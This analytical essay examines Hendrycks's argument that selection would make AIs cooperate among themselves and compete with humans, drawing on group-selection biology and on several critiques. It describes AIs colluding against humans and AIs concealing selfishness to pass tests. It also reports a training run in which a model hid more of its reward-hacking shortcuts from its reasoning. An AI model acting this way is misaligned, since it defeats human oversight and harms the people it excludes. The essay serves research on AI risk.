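# Group selection and cooperation among AIs: Dan Hendrycks's argument that it would exclude humans

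## Group selection in biology and how it produces cooperation

Group selection is natural selection that arises because some groups spread more than others. Biologists since Darwin have used it to explain why animals, including people, help others to their own disadvantage, though they have disagreed about it for much of that time. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) considers the hope that selection between groups could also make artificial intelligences (AIs) cooperative towards people, but rejects it. He expects AIs to cooperate with one another and compete with humans.

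### Fitness, altruism and the conditions for selection

Fitness is how much an individual or a design spreads. For an animal it means the expected number of offspring. Hendrycks defines an AI's fitness as the degree to which it propagates, including through copying and imitation by competitors.

Evolutionary altruism is behaviour by which an organism raises another's fitness and lowers its own, whatever the motive. Samir Okasha's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Biological Altruism* gives the sterile workers of ant and bee colonies as the extreme case. A worker leaves no offspring and spends its life helping the queen have more, presumably without intending to.

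In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for natural selection. Members of a population must differ (variation), later members must resemble the earlier ones they derive from (retention, which in animals is heredity), and the variants must spread at different rates (differential fitness). Because these conditions don't mention genes, Hendrycks can apply them to AI designs that companies copy and modify. He adds a refinement from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, that the trait must help cause its bearers' spread, not merely accompany it.

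Groups, like single organisms, can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection if they differ from one another, new groups resemble the groups they came from, and some groups leave more successors than others.

### Why altruists should lose, and Darwin's answer

Natural selection would seem to remove altruism. Vervet monkeys give alarm calls when they see a predator, which warns the rest of the group but draws the predator's attention to the caller. A monkey that kept quiet would benefit from the others' alarms without the risk of giving its own. It should leave more offspring than its neighbours, and its quiet descendants should take over the group.

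In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin recognized that self-sacrifice was hard to explain by selection among individuals, because a man ready to die for his comrades would often leave no children to inherit his courage. His answer was to consider competition between tribes as well. He wrote that a tribe with many members willing to sacrifice themselves for the common good "would be victorious over most other tribes ...".

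This answer is vulnerable to what Richard Dawkins later called "subversion from within". A single selfish mutant can start the process, even in a tribe of altruists. It benefits from their altruism without making any sacrifices itself, so it out-reproduces them. Individuals also reproduce much faster than groups, so selfishness can spread inside a tribe for many generations before that tribe next wins or loses a war.

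### Hamilton's rule

William Hamilton's solution, published in 1964, did without competition between groups. Suppose that a gene makes an animal share food with its relatives. The sharer loses by it, but the relatives have a better than average chance of carrying the same gene, so the gene can become more common even though the sharer has fewer offspring. Hamilton's rule states when this happens. Helping spreads if

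rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient (both in units of fitness) and r is their relatedness. Between full siblings r is 1/2 and between full cousins 1/8. A helper that gives up one offspring must therefore bring a sibling more than two extra, or a cousin more than eight. Biologists call the process kin selection. (Hendrycks writes the inequality the wrong way round, with the ratio of cost to benefit above relatedness. The conclusion he draws needs the correct version.)

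It is easy to misread r as a measure of how alike two creatures are overall. It measures relatedness compared with the population average. If a is the share of the whole population that carries the helping trait, and q is the chance that the recipient of a carrier's help also carries it, then

r = (q − a) / (1 − a)

If 90% of a population carries the trait, a helper that picks its recipient at random will help a fellow carrier nine times in ten. But r is still zero, because carriers are no more likely than non-carriers to receive help. If 95% of the helper's recipients carry the trait, r is 0.5. If the figure is below 90%, r is negative, and selection works against helping even when it does the helper no harm. Humans share nearly all their DNA with one another, but this similarity doesn't contribute to kin selection because it doesn't distinguish one recipient from another.

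Hamilton moved to this more general definition in the 1970s. Help most commonly reaches other helpers through family ties, but it can do so in other ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it would also happen if a gene for altruism made its carriers prefer a particular feeding ground, because altruists would then keep meeting there.

The requirement also explains why almost all genuine cases of evolutionary altruism are between members of the same species. Behaviour that benefits both parties can evolve between species because neither gives anything up over its lifetime, so they do not need to be related. For example, when a small fish eats parasites off a large one, the small fish gets a meal and the large fish gets cleaned.

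### Selection within groups and between groups

In Darwin's example of competing tribes, selfish members do better within each tribe, but more cooperative tribes do better than less cooperative ones. Multilevel selection is the view that selection acts at both levels and that the combined effect determines which traits spread. In the early 1970s, George Price derived an equation that separates selection within groups from selection between them.

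In words: the change in how common a trait is, multiplied by average fitness, equals a between-group term plus a within-group term. The between-group term measures how far the groups with more of the trait are also the fitter groups. The within-group term measures how far, inside a typical group, the individuals with the trait are fitter than those without it. For groups of equal size, and offspring that exactly resemble their parents, the symbols are

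w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[cov(w, z)]

Here z is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for anyone else, and w is an individual's fitness. Z and W are the averages of z and w in each group, w̄ is the average fitness of the whole population, and Δz̄ is the change in the proportion of cooperators over one generation. Cov is the covariance across groups, cov is the covariance within one group, and E is the average across groups. A covariance is positive when two quantities rise together and negative when one falls as the other rises.

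In a simple example, two groups have ten members each, with 8 cooperators in one group and 2 in the other. Everyone starts with a fitness of 10. Each cooperator gives up 1 unit of fitness to create 5 units, which all ten members of its group, including the cooperator, share equally. Each member therefore receives 0.5 units for every cooperator in its group.

| | Group with 8 cooperators | Group with 2 cooperators | Both together |
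|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness of a cooperator | 13 | 10 | 12.4 (average) |
| Fitness of a non-cooperator | 14 | 11 | 11.6 (average) |
| Mean fitness | 13.2 | 10.8 | 12 |
| Cooperators before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Cooperators after | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

Cooperators become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the whole population. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it happens because most of the cooperators live in the group that grows faster, which produces 132 offspring while the other produces 108.

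Price's equation separates the effect of competition between groups from the effect of competition within them. One group's share of cooperators is 0.3 above the population average and its mean fitness is 1.2 above average, while the other group is below average by the same amounts. The between-group term is therefore 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36. Within each group, a cooperator's fitness is 1 lower than a non-cooperator's, so the covariance between cooperation and fitness is −1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16. Adding the two terms gives 0.20, and dividing by the mean fitness of 12 gives the rise of 1.7 percentage points in the share of cooperators.

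The overall gain in cooperators depends on the two groups being so different. With five cooperators in each, the between-group term would be zero and cooperators would fall to 47.9%. The gain also won't last unless some process keeps renewing the differences between groups. If the two groups never split or mixed, non-cooperators would keep gaining within each until no cooperators remained.

Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of Cooperation by Multilevel Selection*, built such a process into a model. A cooperator pays c to give another member of its group b, and individuals with higher payoffs reproduce faster. Offspring stay in the group where they were born. When a group reaches its maximum size, n, it usually just loses a member at random. Occasionally it splits in two instead, and some other group dies out, which keeps the number of groups at m. Cooperative groups fill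 up sooner and so split more often. Traulsen and Nowak found that selection favours cooperation when

b/c > 1 + n/m

With 20 groups of at most 10 members, the benefit has to exceed one and a half times the cost. If the maximum size is 100 instead, the benefit has to exceed six times the cost. Cooperation does better when groups are small, because a few cooperators can take one over by luck, and when there are many groups, because there are more contests between them.

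The formula is simple partly because it assumes that there are many groups, that groups rarely split, that payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, and that nobody migrates. Migration raises the threshold because it lets selfish individuals into groups that had none.

### Muir's hens

The best-known demonstration that selection between groups can work quickly comes from poultry breeding. Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death, so the industry usually trims their beaks. In 1982 the animal breeder William Muir began an experiment with White Leghorns to see whether breeding could solve the problem instead. He housed each sire's daughters together in a nine-bird cage and kept or rejected the whole family based on the cage's overall performance (Muir 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*).

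Between the second generation and the sixth, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%. Average survival over the year rose from 169 days to 348, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Much of the increase in eggs came from hens staying alive, though the rate of lay also improved, from 52 to 68 eggs per hundred hen-days. Most of the gain in survival came by the third generation, which surprised Muir.

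His control was an unselected line housed one hen to a cage, where mortality was 9.1%. This is a demanding standard in one way, since a hen caged alone can't be pecked by others, but it doesn't show how unselected hens would have fared in groups. In a companion paper, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Craig and Muir (1996) put the selected stock, the control stock and a commercial strain into 12-hen cages with their beaks intact. The Poultry Site's *New Gentler Line of Laying Hens Developed* (2009) gives mortality in communal cages as 20% for the selected line, 54% for the control and 89% for the commercial line.

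Why does breeding from the best individual hens not do as well? Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, explain it by splitting a hen's genetic value in two. Her genes affect her own survival once, and the survival of each of her cage mates as well:

total value = direct effect + (n − 1) × social effect

Suppose a hen's genes add 10 days to her own life but take 2 days from each of her eight cage mates. A breeder who selects individual hens for long life will pick her, even though her genes reduce the flock's combined lifespan by 6 days. Selecting whole cages by their combined lifespan avoids this mistake. Individual selection also backfires in other species. In flour beetles, selecting individuals for larger populations produced a smaller population in the next generation.

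Muir's 1996 experiment compared group-selected hens with unselected birds, but popular accounts usually describe it as a comparison between group and individual selection. In ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, for example, the biologist David Sloan Wilson describes one line bred from the best hen in each cage and another bred from the best cages. The popular conclusion still seems right, because Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) write in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* that individual selection from the same base stock made survival worse.

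A more serious qualification is that the hens in each cage were half-sisters, so the experiment involved kin selection as much as group selection. In the quail study, Muir and his co-authors tested how much this matters. They bred quail for body weight, 16 to a cage, using the same statistical method throughout, and varied only whether cage mates were kin. Birds in family groups gained 1.30 grams per round of selection, compared with 0.13 grams in random groups. Mortality was 6.6% in the family groups and 8.5% in the random ones. Ellen and colleagues conclude more generally that group selection is efficient only when the members of a group are sufficiently related.

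The evolution of Muir's hens was also domestication, because a breeder chose which cages would reproduce and could make the competition between groups as strong as he liked. The result shows that cooperative behaviour can respond quickly to selection between groups. Biologists have disagreed for sixty years about how often selection between groups is that strong in nature.

### The dispute over group selection

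The founders of modern evolutionary theory, R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright, knew that group selection could in principle produce altruism but doubted that it mattered much. Many field biologists were less careful and assumed that animals act for the good of the species. V. C. Wynne-Edwards made this assumption explicit in a 1962 book, where he argued that animals limit their own breeding so that the population does not exhaust its food, and that groups that did not do this died out.

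George Williams and John Maynard Smith replied within a few years. Williams argued that biologists should not invoke the good of the group where individual advantage explains the same facts. A bird that lays few eggs, for example, may be raising as many chicks as it can feed. Maynard Smith used a mathematical model of mice that live in separate haystacks for several generations before they disperse and mix, and found that altruism survived only under narrow conditions. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, list the conditions identified in this period as small groups, little migration, high relatedness within groups, and whole groups that die out or multiply. By the 1970s most evolutionary biologists had dropped group selection, although *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* finds that arguments like Wynne-Edwards's are still common in microbiology.

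David Sloan Wilson never abandoned group selection. In *Unto Others* (1998), he and the philosopher Elliott Sober defended a version based only on how individuals fare in groups of different composition, not on the good of the species. The example of the two groups of ten uses this approach.

Part of the argument that followed was about the meaning of "altruism". In a group of ten, a cooperator gives up 1 and gets back 0.5 of the 5 it creates, so it loses overall. In a group of four, it would get back 1.25 and gain overall, but neighbours who gave up nothing would gain more. Wilson calls this altruism that needs group selection, because the cooperator does worse than the others in its group. His critics call it self-interest, because the cooperator does better than if it had not cooperated. Reference works disagree about which usage is normal. The Stanford entry treats an absolute loss of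 fitness as the standard meaning of altruism, whereas the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection* says biologists typically apply the word to any trait that involves a sacrifice, whether or not it causes a net loss.

The dispute became public in 2010, when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and the ant specialist E. O. Wilson argued in *Nature* that kin selection theory rests on assumptions that real populations rarely meet, and that standard models of natural selection explain insect societies without it. In 2011 the journal published a reply in which more than 130 signatories argued that the three had misunderstood the theory and overlooked decades of evidence for it.

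Critics of group selection still complain that there are few examples of it in nature. In *David Barash disses group selection as an explanation for altruism* (2015), published on Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne could think of only one or two, neither in humans.

Many theorists now see kin selection and the newer group selection as two descriptions of one process. The Stanford entry calls them mathematically equivalent "in most if not all cases", and the two groups of ten illustrate this. For a cooperator picked at random from the twenty individuals, an average of 68% of its group cooperates, compared with 50% of the whole population, so r is (0.68 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.36. (The between-group term was also 0.36, but only by coincidence.) With b at 5 and c at 1, rb − c is 0.8. Multiplying this by the trait's variance in the whole population, 0.25, gives 0.20, the same total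 as Price's equation gave.

If a large population formed new groups of ten at random every generation, r would drop to about 0.1, which is only the cooperator's own share of the benefit it produces. Then rb would be 0.5, less than the cost, and cooperators would decline. Altruism survives under either calculation only if help goes disproportionately to other helpers.

The mathematical equivalence of kin selection and group selection does not settle whether they describe the same causes. Suppose one herd happens to contain more fast runners, whose speed helps only themselves. That herd will have higher average fitness, and Price's equation will count the difference under the between-group term, even though living in a herd did not cause it. Partly for this reason, theorists mostly qualify the claim of equivalence. Of the 68 studies in Martins and Nomura's review that discuss it in substance,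 12 affirm it outright, 53 qualify it and 3 reject it. *Contrasting views of kin selection assessed* (2014) describes the assessment of Jonathan Birch and Okasha, who thought that both camps had got some things right and had sometimes talked past each other. Hendrycks presents kin selection and group selection as separate mechanisms that both turn AIs against humans. If they are the same process, they give him one reason to expect this rather than two.

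## Hendrycks's argument that cooperating AIs will exclude humans

Hendrycks discusses group selection in reply to an objection to his argument that AIs will evolve and that the most influential ones will be selfish. The objection is that evolution also produces altruism, so it might make AIs kind to people. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed, and in some chains of bacteria about every tenth cell kills itself to supply the others with nitrogen. In section 3 of the paper, Hendrycks goes through the mechanisms behind such behaviour and argues that most of them would fail to protect humans or even backfire.

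To answer the objection, Hendrycks only needs to show that group selection would not make AIs help humans. He also makes the stronger claim that it would turn AIs against humans.

Hendrycks first considers reciprocity. An animal may help another because it is likely to get help in return, or because a reputation for helpfulness attracts help from third parties. Either way, the partner must have something worth giving. Hendrycks accepts that AIs about as capable as humans might reciprocate with people. He thinks that far more capable AIs would gain little from doing so, much as people rarely cooperate with ravens. In his lecture slides, *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2024) is blunter and sees "no upside to reciprocating with humans" for advanced AIs. Such AIs could still reciprocate with one another.

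### The argument in five premises

The argument about group selection takes up little more than a paragraph of section 3.3. Hendrycks writes "group selection" and does not use the term "multilevel selection". Elsewhere in the paper he cites Price's equation to show that evolution doesn't depend on genes, but he does not use the version that separates selection within groups from selection between them. His argument has five premises:

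1. AIs evolve by natural selection.
2. Selection between groups favours AIs that cooperate within their group.
3. Such cooperation brings hostility between groups.
4. Groups made up only of AIs beat mixed groups of AIs and humans, unless the humans add value.
5. AIs will see one another as their group.

He concludes that AIs will tend to cooperate with one another and compete with humans.

Hendrycks supports some of these premises better than others. He bases the first on Lewontin's conditions, though Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, dispute how well natural selection describes AI development. He supports the second by quoting Darwin on tribes. Earlier in the paper, he argues for AI-only groups by comparing a group of humans and AIs to a jury of adults and toddlers. He adds that a person can keep up only 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, while an AI might maintain millions.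 He offers little support for the claim that AIs will see one another as their group, beyond remarking that they have more in common with each other than with humans.

Under this argument, humans could lose out even if no AI were hostile to them. If AI-only groups perform better, firms and states that keep people in important roles will shrink. Hostility between groups would make things worse.

### What counts as selfish

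Section 3 is titled "Natural Selection Favors Selfish AIs", which seems to contradict the prediction that AIs will cooperate with one another. In appendix A.2, Hendrycks explains that for simplicity he often describes AIs as selfish if they are altruistic towards other AIs but not towards humans. Selfishness in his sense is about spreading information. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual, but her sisters and the queen carry much of the same information, and her death helps that information spread.

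Under this definition, an AI that gave up everything for other AIs would still be selfish, so no amount of altruism among AIs could count against the conclusion that natural selection favours selfish AIs. The definition also covers AIs that mean no harm. One of Hendrycks's examples is an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless, perhaps without knowing what a human is.

The bee example supports less than Hendrycks concludes from it. A bee's sisters carry the same heritable information as she does, but two AIs that rival companies built from different code and data may share much less. If one of those AIs made a sacrifice for the other, the sacrifice would be altruistic even in the information-centred sense.

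He also infers motives from selfishness too quickly. In the introduction, he says the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, which he explains as having "no motivation to cooperate with humans". But an AI might spread its information by cooperating with humans, and might cooperate because it cares about them.

Elliott Thornley raised this problem on 30 March 2023, the day Hendrycks posted the paper's summary, *AI and Evolution*, to the Effective Altruism Forum. Thornley commented under the post as EJT, and his profile described him as a philosophy fellow at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs.

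Thornley distinguishes evolutionary altruism from what he calls functional altruism, which is behaviour motivated by an intrinsic concern for others' welfare. Parents who care for their child are usually functional altruists but not evolutionary altruists, because the child carries on their genes. A babysitter who works only for the money may be an evolutionary altruist but not a functional one, if the long hours help someone else's baby grow up and leave the babysitter with fewer children. So even if evolution favours AIs that are selfish in the evolutionary sense, those AIs may still care about people, as long as caring helps them spread.

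Thornley thinks it could, because people are more likely to preserve and copy AIs that seem to care about them. An AI could fake concern and cheat whenever it would benefit. Thornley replies that this takes patience and skill at deception, so people might be able to select against such AIs before they acquire those abilities. How reassuring this is depends on how much control humans keep over which AIs spread.

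### Errors in the biology

Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule with the inequality reversed, but this does not weaken his argument. Read literally, his version implies that selection favours helping strangers over relatives, and that AIs would readily make sacrifices for humans. He plainly means the opposite, and the rest of his paragraph makes sense once the inequality is corrected.

Hendrycks adds that humans are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and would not like AIs to treat them the way humans treat cows. This compares overall similarity, which is not what relatedness means in Hamilton's rule. The confusion makes no difference for humans. They don't carry an AI's heritable design, so on either measure kin selection would not favor AIs that help them.

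It matters more for his claim that kin selection will make AIs nepotistic towards one another. Suppose 30% of AIs descend from one company's model and have a heritable tendency to help copies of it. If 90% of their help reaches other carriers of the tendency, r is (0.9 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.86, and the tendency spreads easily. If they helped only other companies' AIs, which don't carry it, r would be −0.3 / 0.7, or about −0.43. Selection would then work against helping even if helping did the carriers no direct harm, because it would benefit their competitors.

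So kin selection predicts that an AI will be loyal to AIs of its own design, not to AIs in general. Hendrycks comes close to this view in his appendix, where he says an agent may do better to compete with another agent than to collude with it if their information is dissimilar.

Hendrycks's account of group selection uses the wrong condition. He says that group selection only makes sense when a group is more effective than some part of it would be after breaking off. That is a test of whether a coalition is stable, and game theorists apply it to alliances and cartels, where some members may gain by leaving together. For cooperation to spread by multilevel selection, cooperators must instead gain more from competition between groups than they lose within them.

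A group can meet one condition and fail the other. In the earlier group of ten, each of the eight cooperators had a fitness of 13. If the eight left, they would share their benefits among eight instead of ten, and each would have a fitness of 14. The group therefore fails the break-off condition. Yet while it stayed together, selection between groups raised cooperators from 50% to 51.7% of the whole population. Conversely, a group whose members all needed one another would meet the break-off condition even if it had no rivals, and without rivals there could be no selection between groups.

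AIs might still do better without humans, but this is an economic prediction, and the biology of group selection doesn't support it. It also matters whether the AIs, or the people who deploy them, can form separate groups and take the resources they need with them. A hen, for example, can't move to another cage even if she would do better there.

### Whether altruistic AIs could keep egoists out

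Thornley also comments that Hendrycks may be underrating group selection. Altruistic groups in nature are vulnerable to egoists, who either fake altruism to get in or are born to two altruists through a mutation. Thornley suggests that AIs could prevent both. If they can examine each other's source code, they can tell altruists from egoists with high accuracy. They would also have reason to make sure that any AIs they create share their goals. Groups of altruists protected in this way would probably outcompete groups of egoists.

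This works better when altruists are already common. Suppose that a code check passes 95% of altruists and 5% of egoists, and that altruists help only those who pass. If half of all AIs are altruists, then 95% of those who pass are altruists, r is 0.9, and altruism spreads if the benefit is more than about 1.1 times the cost. If only 1% of AIs are altruists, then 16% of those who pass are altruists, r is about 0.15, and the benefit has to be more than about 6.6 times the cost.

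A check this accurate may be hard to build. Today's AIs are neural networks, whose behaviour depends mostly on billions of learned numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. Hendrycks also warns of self-deception. An AI that sincerely believed its dangerous plan was safe could pass a test of its honesty. Identical copies of a model could recognise each other more easily, by comparing files without understanding what the files do.

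Mutations may also come from people. In his paper's opening scenario, Hendrycks imagines less responsible companies replacing the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Even if altruistic AIs were careful about how they made their own successors, they could do little about egoists that someone else had made from the same model.

Thornley doesn't claim that these groups would include humans, and his mechanism suggests that they wouldn't. Humans have no source code to show, so they could not prove their altruism in the same way. AIs that could rely on one another would also need people less. If Thornley is right about group selection, Hendrycks's second premise is stronger and humans are more likely to be excluded, though Thornley's point about motives is more encouraging.

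Schneider-Joseph develops a similar hope in a comment on the Alignment Forum, where Hendrycks posted the same summary. He quotes the philosopher Richard Joyce, who points out that evolution produces psychological mechanisms, and that the behaviour they cause need not itself be adaptive. AIs might learn altruism towards other AIs that is broad enough to include humans. Or they might learn to care about humans while humans still have something to offer, and keep doing so afterwards. Similarly, some people campaign against factory farming, although farm animals can't repay them.

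Hendrycks uses this same case as a warning, and it offers humans limited reassurance, since the campaigners have not stopped factory farming. Competition could also weaken such concern. Hendrycks expects that AIs able to edit their own values would be under pressure to value fitness above everything else, which he calls "fitness convergence". Thornley answers a similar worry by suggesting that caring AIs could put all their resources into copying themselves while competition is intense, and turn to human welfare once it eases. That works only if competition does ease and humans survive until then.

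### Whether cooperation within groups brings hostility between them

Hendrycks cites chimpanzees as evidence of hostility between groups, because they are often altruistic within their own troop but vicious towards other troops. However, selection between groups can happen without fighting. In the example with two groups of ten, the more cooperative group simply grew faster. Muir's hens competed without attacking hens in other cages, and selection between cages reduced deaths.

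A model of human prehistory gives Hendrycks better support. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated groups of people under conditions meant to resemble the late Pleistocene and early Holocene. Each individual was either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to outsiders) or tolerant. Altruists helped their group to their own disadvantage. Tolerant individuals gained from peaceful exchange with other groups, which parochial ones gave up. Only those who were both altruistic and parochial fought in wars. They risked death, but groups with more fighters tended to win, and the winners' descendants replaced some of the losers.

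Choi and Bowles found that neither altruism nor parochialism would have been viable alone, but that the two could evolve together. The simulated populations spent most of their time in one of two states. In one, parochial altruists were common and wars were frequent. In the other, most individuals were tolerant but not altruistic, and wars were rare.

The model supports Hendrycks's view that generosity within a group and hostility towards outsiders go together, but it doesn't show that cooperation by itself makes groups hostile. In the model, parochialism led to wars, and the wars made altruism worthwhile. The peaceful state also depended on profitable exchange with outsiders, so it offers humans much the same protection as reciprocity does and would probably fail at the same point, when humans have nothing left to trade.

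Bonobos are a counterexample from nature. For *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos* (2023), Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck followed 31 adults from two groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo for two years. The bonobos groomed, shared food and formed coalitions with members of the other group, even when they were unrelated and got no immediate payoff. Those that cooperated more within their own group were also more likely to cooperate with the other group, especially with its cooperative members.

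Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, so Hendrycks could have drawn the opposite lesson from them. Two groups at one site can't show how common such tolerance is, and the outsiders were other bonobos, who could return a favour later. Still, hostility between groups seems to depend on circumstances, such as how much they have to gain from fighting or from exchange. When it does arise, it may first be directed at members of the same species. Chimpanzee troops fight other chimpanzee troops, and the closest rivals of a group of AIs may well be other AIs.

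### The AI Leviathan

The defence against selfish AIs that Hendrycks calls perhaps the best also relies on AIs cooperating. He takes the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that people, unlike many other social animals, band together to stop the strongest from dominating them, an arrangement he called a reverse dominance hierarchy. Weapons make this easier, since a small person with a pistol can defeat a large one. Hendrycks proposes that AIs with differing goals should likewise combine, with help from humans, against any AI that tries to seize power. He calls the result an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's term for a collective with a monopoly on the legitimate use of violence.

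Hendrycks acknowledges that a Leviathan can't restrain an AI that is stronger than all the others combined, and that power often becomes highly concentrated. There may also be no equivalent of the pistol if advanced AIs have few vulnerabilities. Most seriously, he warns that helping AIs to cooperate "would be catastrophic if they decided to collude against humans".

To prevent this, Hendrycks wants AIs and humans to depend on each other, as reef-building corals and the algae inside them do. The algae give the coral up to 90% of the organic material they produce, and get shelter and raw materials in return. Since humans would have little to offer advanced AIs, he suggests designing AIs so that they can't function properly without human wellbeing. But he considers this dependence artificial, thinks AIs may eventually evolve ways around it, and recommends it mainly for the short term.

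The Leviathan proposal is hard to reconcile with Hendrycks's argument about group selection. In section 3.3, he expects AIs to cooperate with one another and compete with humans. But when he introduces the Leviathan, he says that AIs pursuing their own goals could by default create an "anarchic free-for-all", and he wants to help them cooperate. If AIs see one another as a single group, a Leviathan would make that group better organised. If they are divided, humans may find allies among them, but then the fifth premise is doubtful. Hendrycks thinks that several AIs with different aims may well pose less danger than one dominant AI, which is much easier to believe if the AIs don't side with each other against humans.

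Section 7.3 of his textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), returns to these ideas. Its online summary, *Cooperation*, states the argument about group selection more cautiously than the paper does. The paper predicted that AIs would favour other AIs over humans. According to the summary, competition between groups makes agents cooperate within them, which could lead to undesirable behaviour if AIs favour other AIs over humans. The summary adds that reciprocity with humans may also fail because people may take much longer than AIs to return a favour.

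In the book, Hendrycks still expects evolutionary pressures to promote selfish and undesirable AI behaviour by default. But section 7.3 also discusses cooperation between the organisations that build AIs. His example is OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" developer under certain conditions and to assist it instead. If companies made and kept such promises, they would weaken the competition that his argument depends on.

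## Human control over which AIs spread

Hendrycks's argument about group selection depends on his first premise, that AIs evolve by natural selection. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich grant that AI development may meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. But they point out that dog breeding meets them too, and many breeds are meek and obedient. So they think the premise is true only in a sense too weak to predict that AIs will be selfish.

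### Domesticated AIs

Boudry and Friederich use a framework from Godfrey-Smith called Darwinian spaces. Godfrey-Smith grades processes on several scales instead of simply classing them as natural selection or not. These scales include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how gradually fitness changes as a design changes, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Empires are a marginal case of natural selection, since successful ones grow but don't clearly reproduce.

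By this measure, AI development is not very Darwinian. Companies copy ideas from their rivals, so an AI doesn't inherit its features from just one or two parents. Engineers sometimes replace a whole design, whereas evolution in nature mostly proceeds by small changes. In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) adds that large populations of variants, regular generations and differential survival seem limited or absent in AI.

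Such differences don't make AIs safer by themselves. Bacteria also take genes from unrelated lineages, and antibiotic resistance can spread this way, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out. In Boudry and Friederich's view, people choose which AIs to keep and can partly foresee what a change will do, and this matters most for whether AIs become selfish.

The usual test of domestication is whether humans control reproduction. House cats barely qualify, since most choose their own mates. Dogs do qualify, and breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich think AIs are in the same position as dogs, because developers decide which systems to build and release, and GPT-5, for example, didn't come from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

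They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's conditions, which are easy to meet, to show that AIs will evolve, but then expects the results of blind selection, in which nobody chooses which AIs spread. The accusation seems right, but it doesn't settle which traits the breeders will choose. An army could breed AIs to kill, just as people bred some dogs to fight.

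In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen raised the related objection that Hendrycks offers no formal model and neglects users, who will choose AIs that please them. Thornley's hope that people will copy AIs that seem to care about them relies on the same process. Users' choices probably do shape AIs, but not always for the better, since an AI that flatters its users may please them without serving their interests. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, writes that companies, regulators and consumers have pushed AIs towards obedience and helpfulness, to the point of making them "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic".

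Formal models of AI evolution have since begun to appear. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) covers Darwinian evolution, by selection among existing variants, and Lamarckian evolution, in which later AIs inherit what earlier ones learned. It also covers a third kind, in which agents decide where to search for improvements. In the model, AIs have to adapt to an environment that changes permanently. To answer Cowen, a model would also need to include users and developers who choose between AIs that treat people differently.

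### What competition makes developers choose

Hendrycks anticipated the objection about breeding in appendix A.2, where he says that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance, and that competition dictates what developers select. A company that insists on a scrupulous AI may lose business to a less strict rival, and then has to copy the rival or shrink. He also expects oversight to weaken over time, as firms whose AIs have gone months without a mistake stop checking the AIs' work to save money.

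Boudry and Friederich respond with two examples of technologies that became safer under competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, because passengers care about safety. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although early critics predicted that a race to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards.

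These examples show that competition need not favour dangerous designs. But regulation also helped make both industries safer, and Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate. A reactor has well-understood ways to fail, such as a loss of coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI could fail in ways that nobody has thought of. Developers also understand little of how their AIs work inside. Boudry and Friederich reply that for most of history breeders knew nothing of molecular genetics and still domesticated animals and plants, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

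The comparison with airlines also depends on who gets hurt. Passengers choose the airline and bear the risk. If an AI raises a firm's profits by harming people who aren't customers, the firm may lose nothing unless courts or regulators step in.

### Selection against visible selfishness

Hendrycks's other reply in the appendix is that selecting against visible selfishness can favour AIs that conceal it. Suppose a developer has 1,000 variants of an AI, of which 900 are harmless, 80 are openly selfish and 20 are secretly selfish. A test removes nine-tenths of the openly selfish variants and none of the others. The share of selfish variants drops from 10% to 3%, but 20 of the remaining 28 are secretly selfish. If these also spread 10% faster per generation than the harmless variants, they will outnumber them after 40 generations.

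Boudry and Friederich object that an AI has no reason to hide selfishness unless it is already selfish, so the argument may be circular. They also doubt that AIs could gradually become more selfish over many generations without their designers responding effectively.

An accident at Google weakens the charge of circularity. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning a model writes while working on a task. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share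 of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

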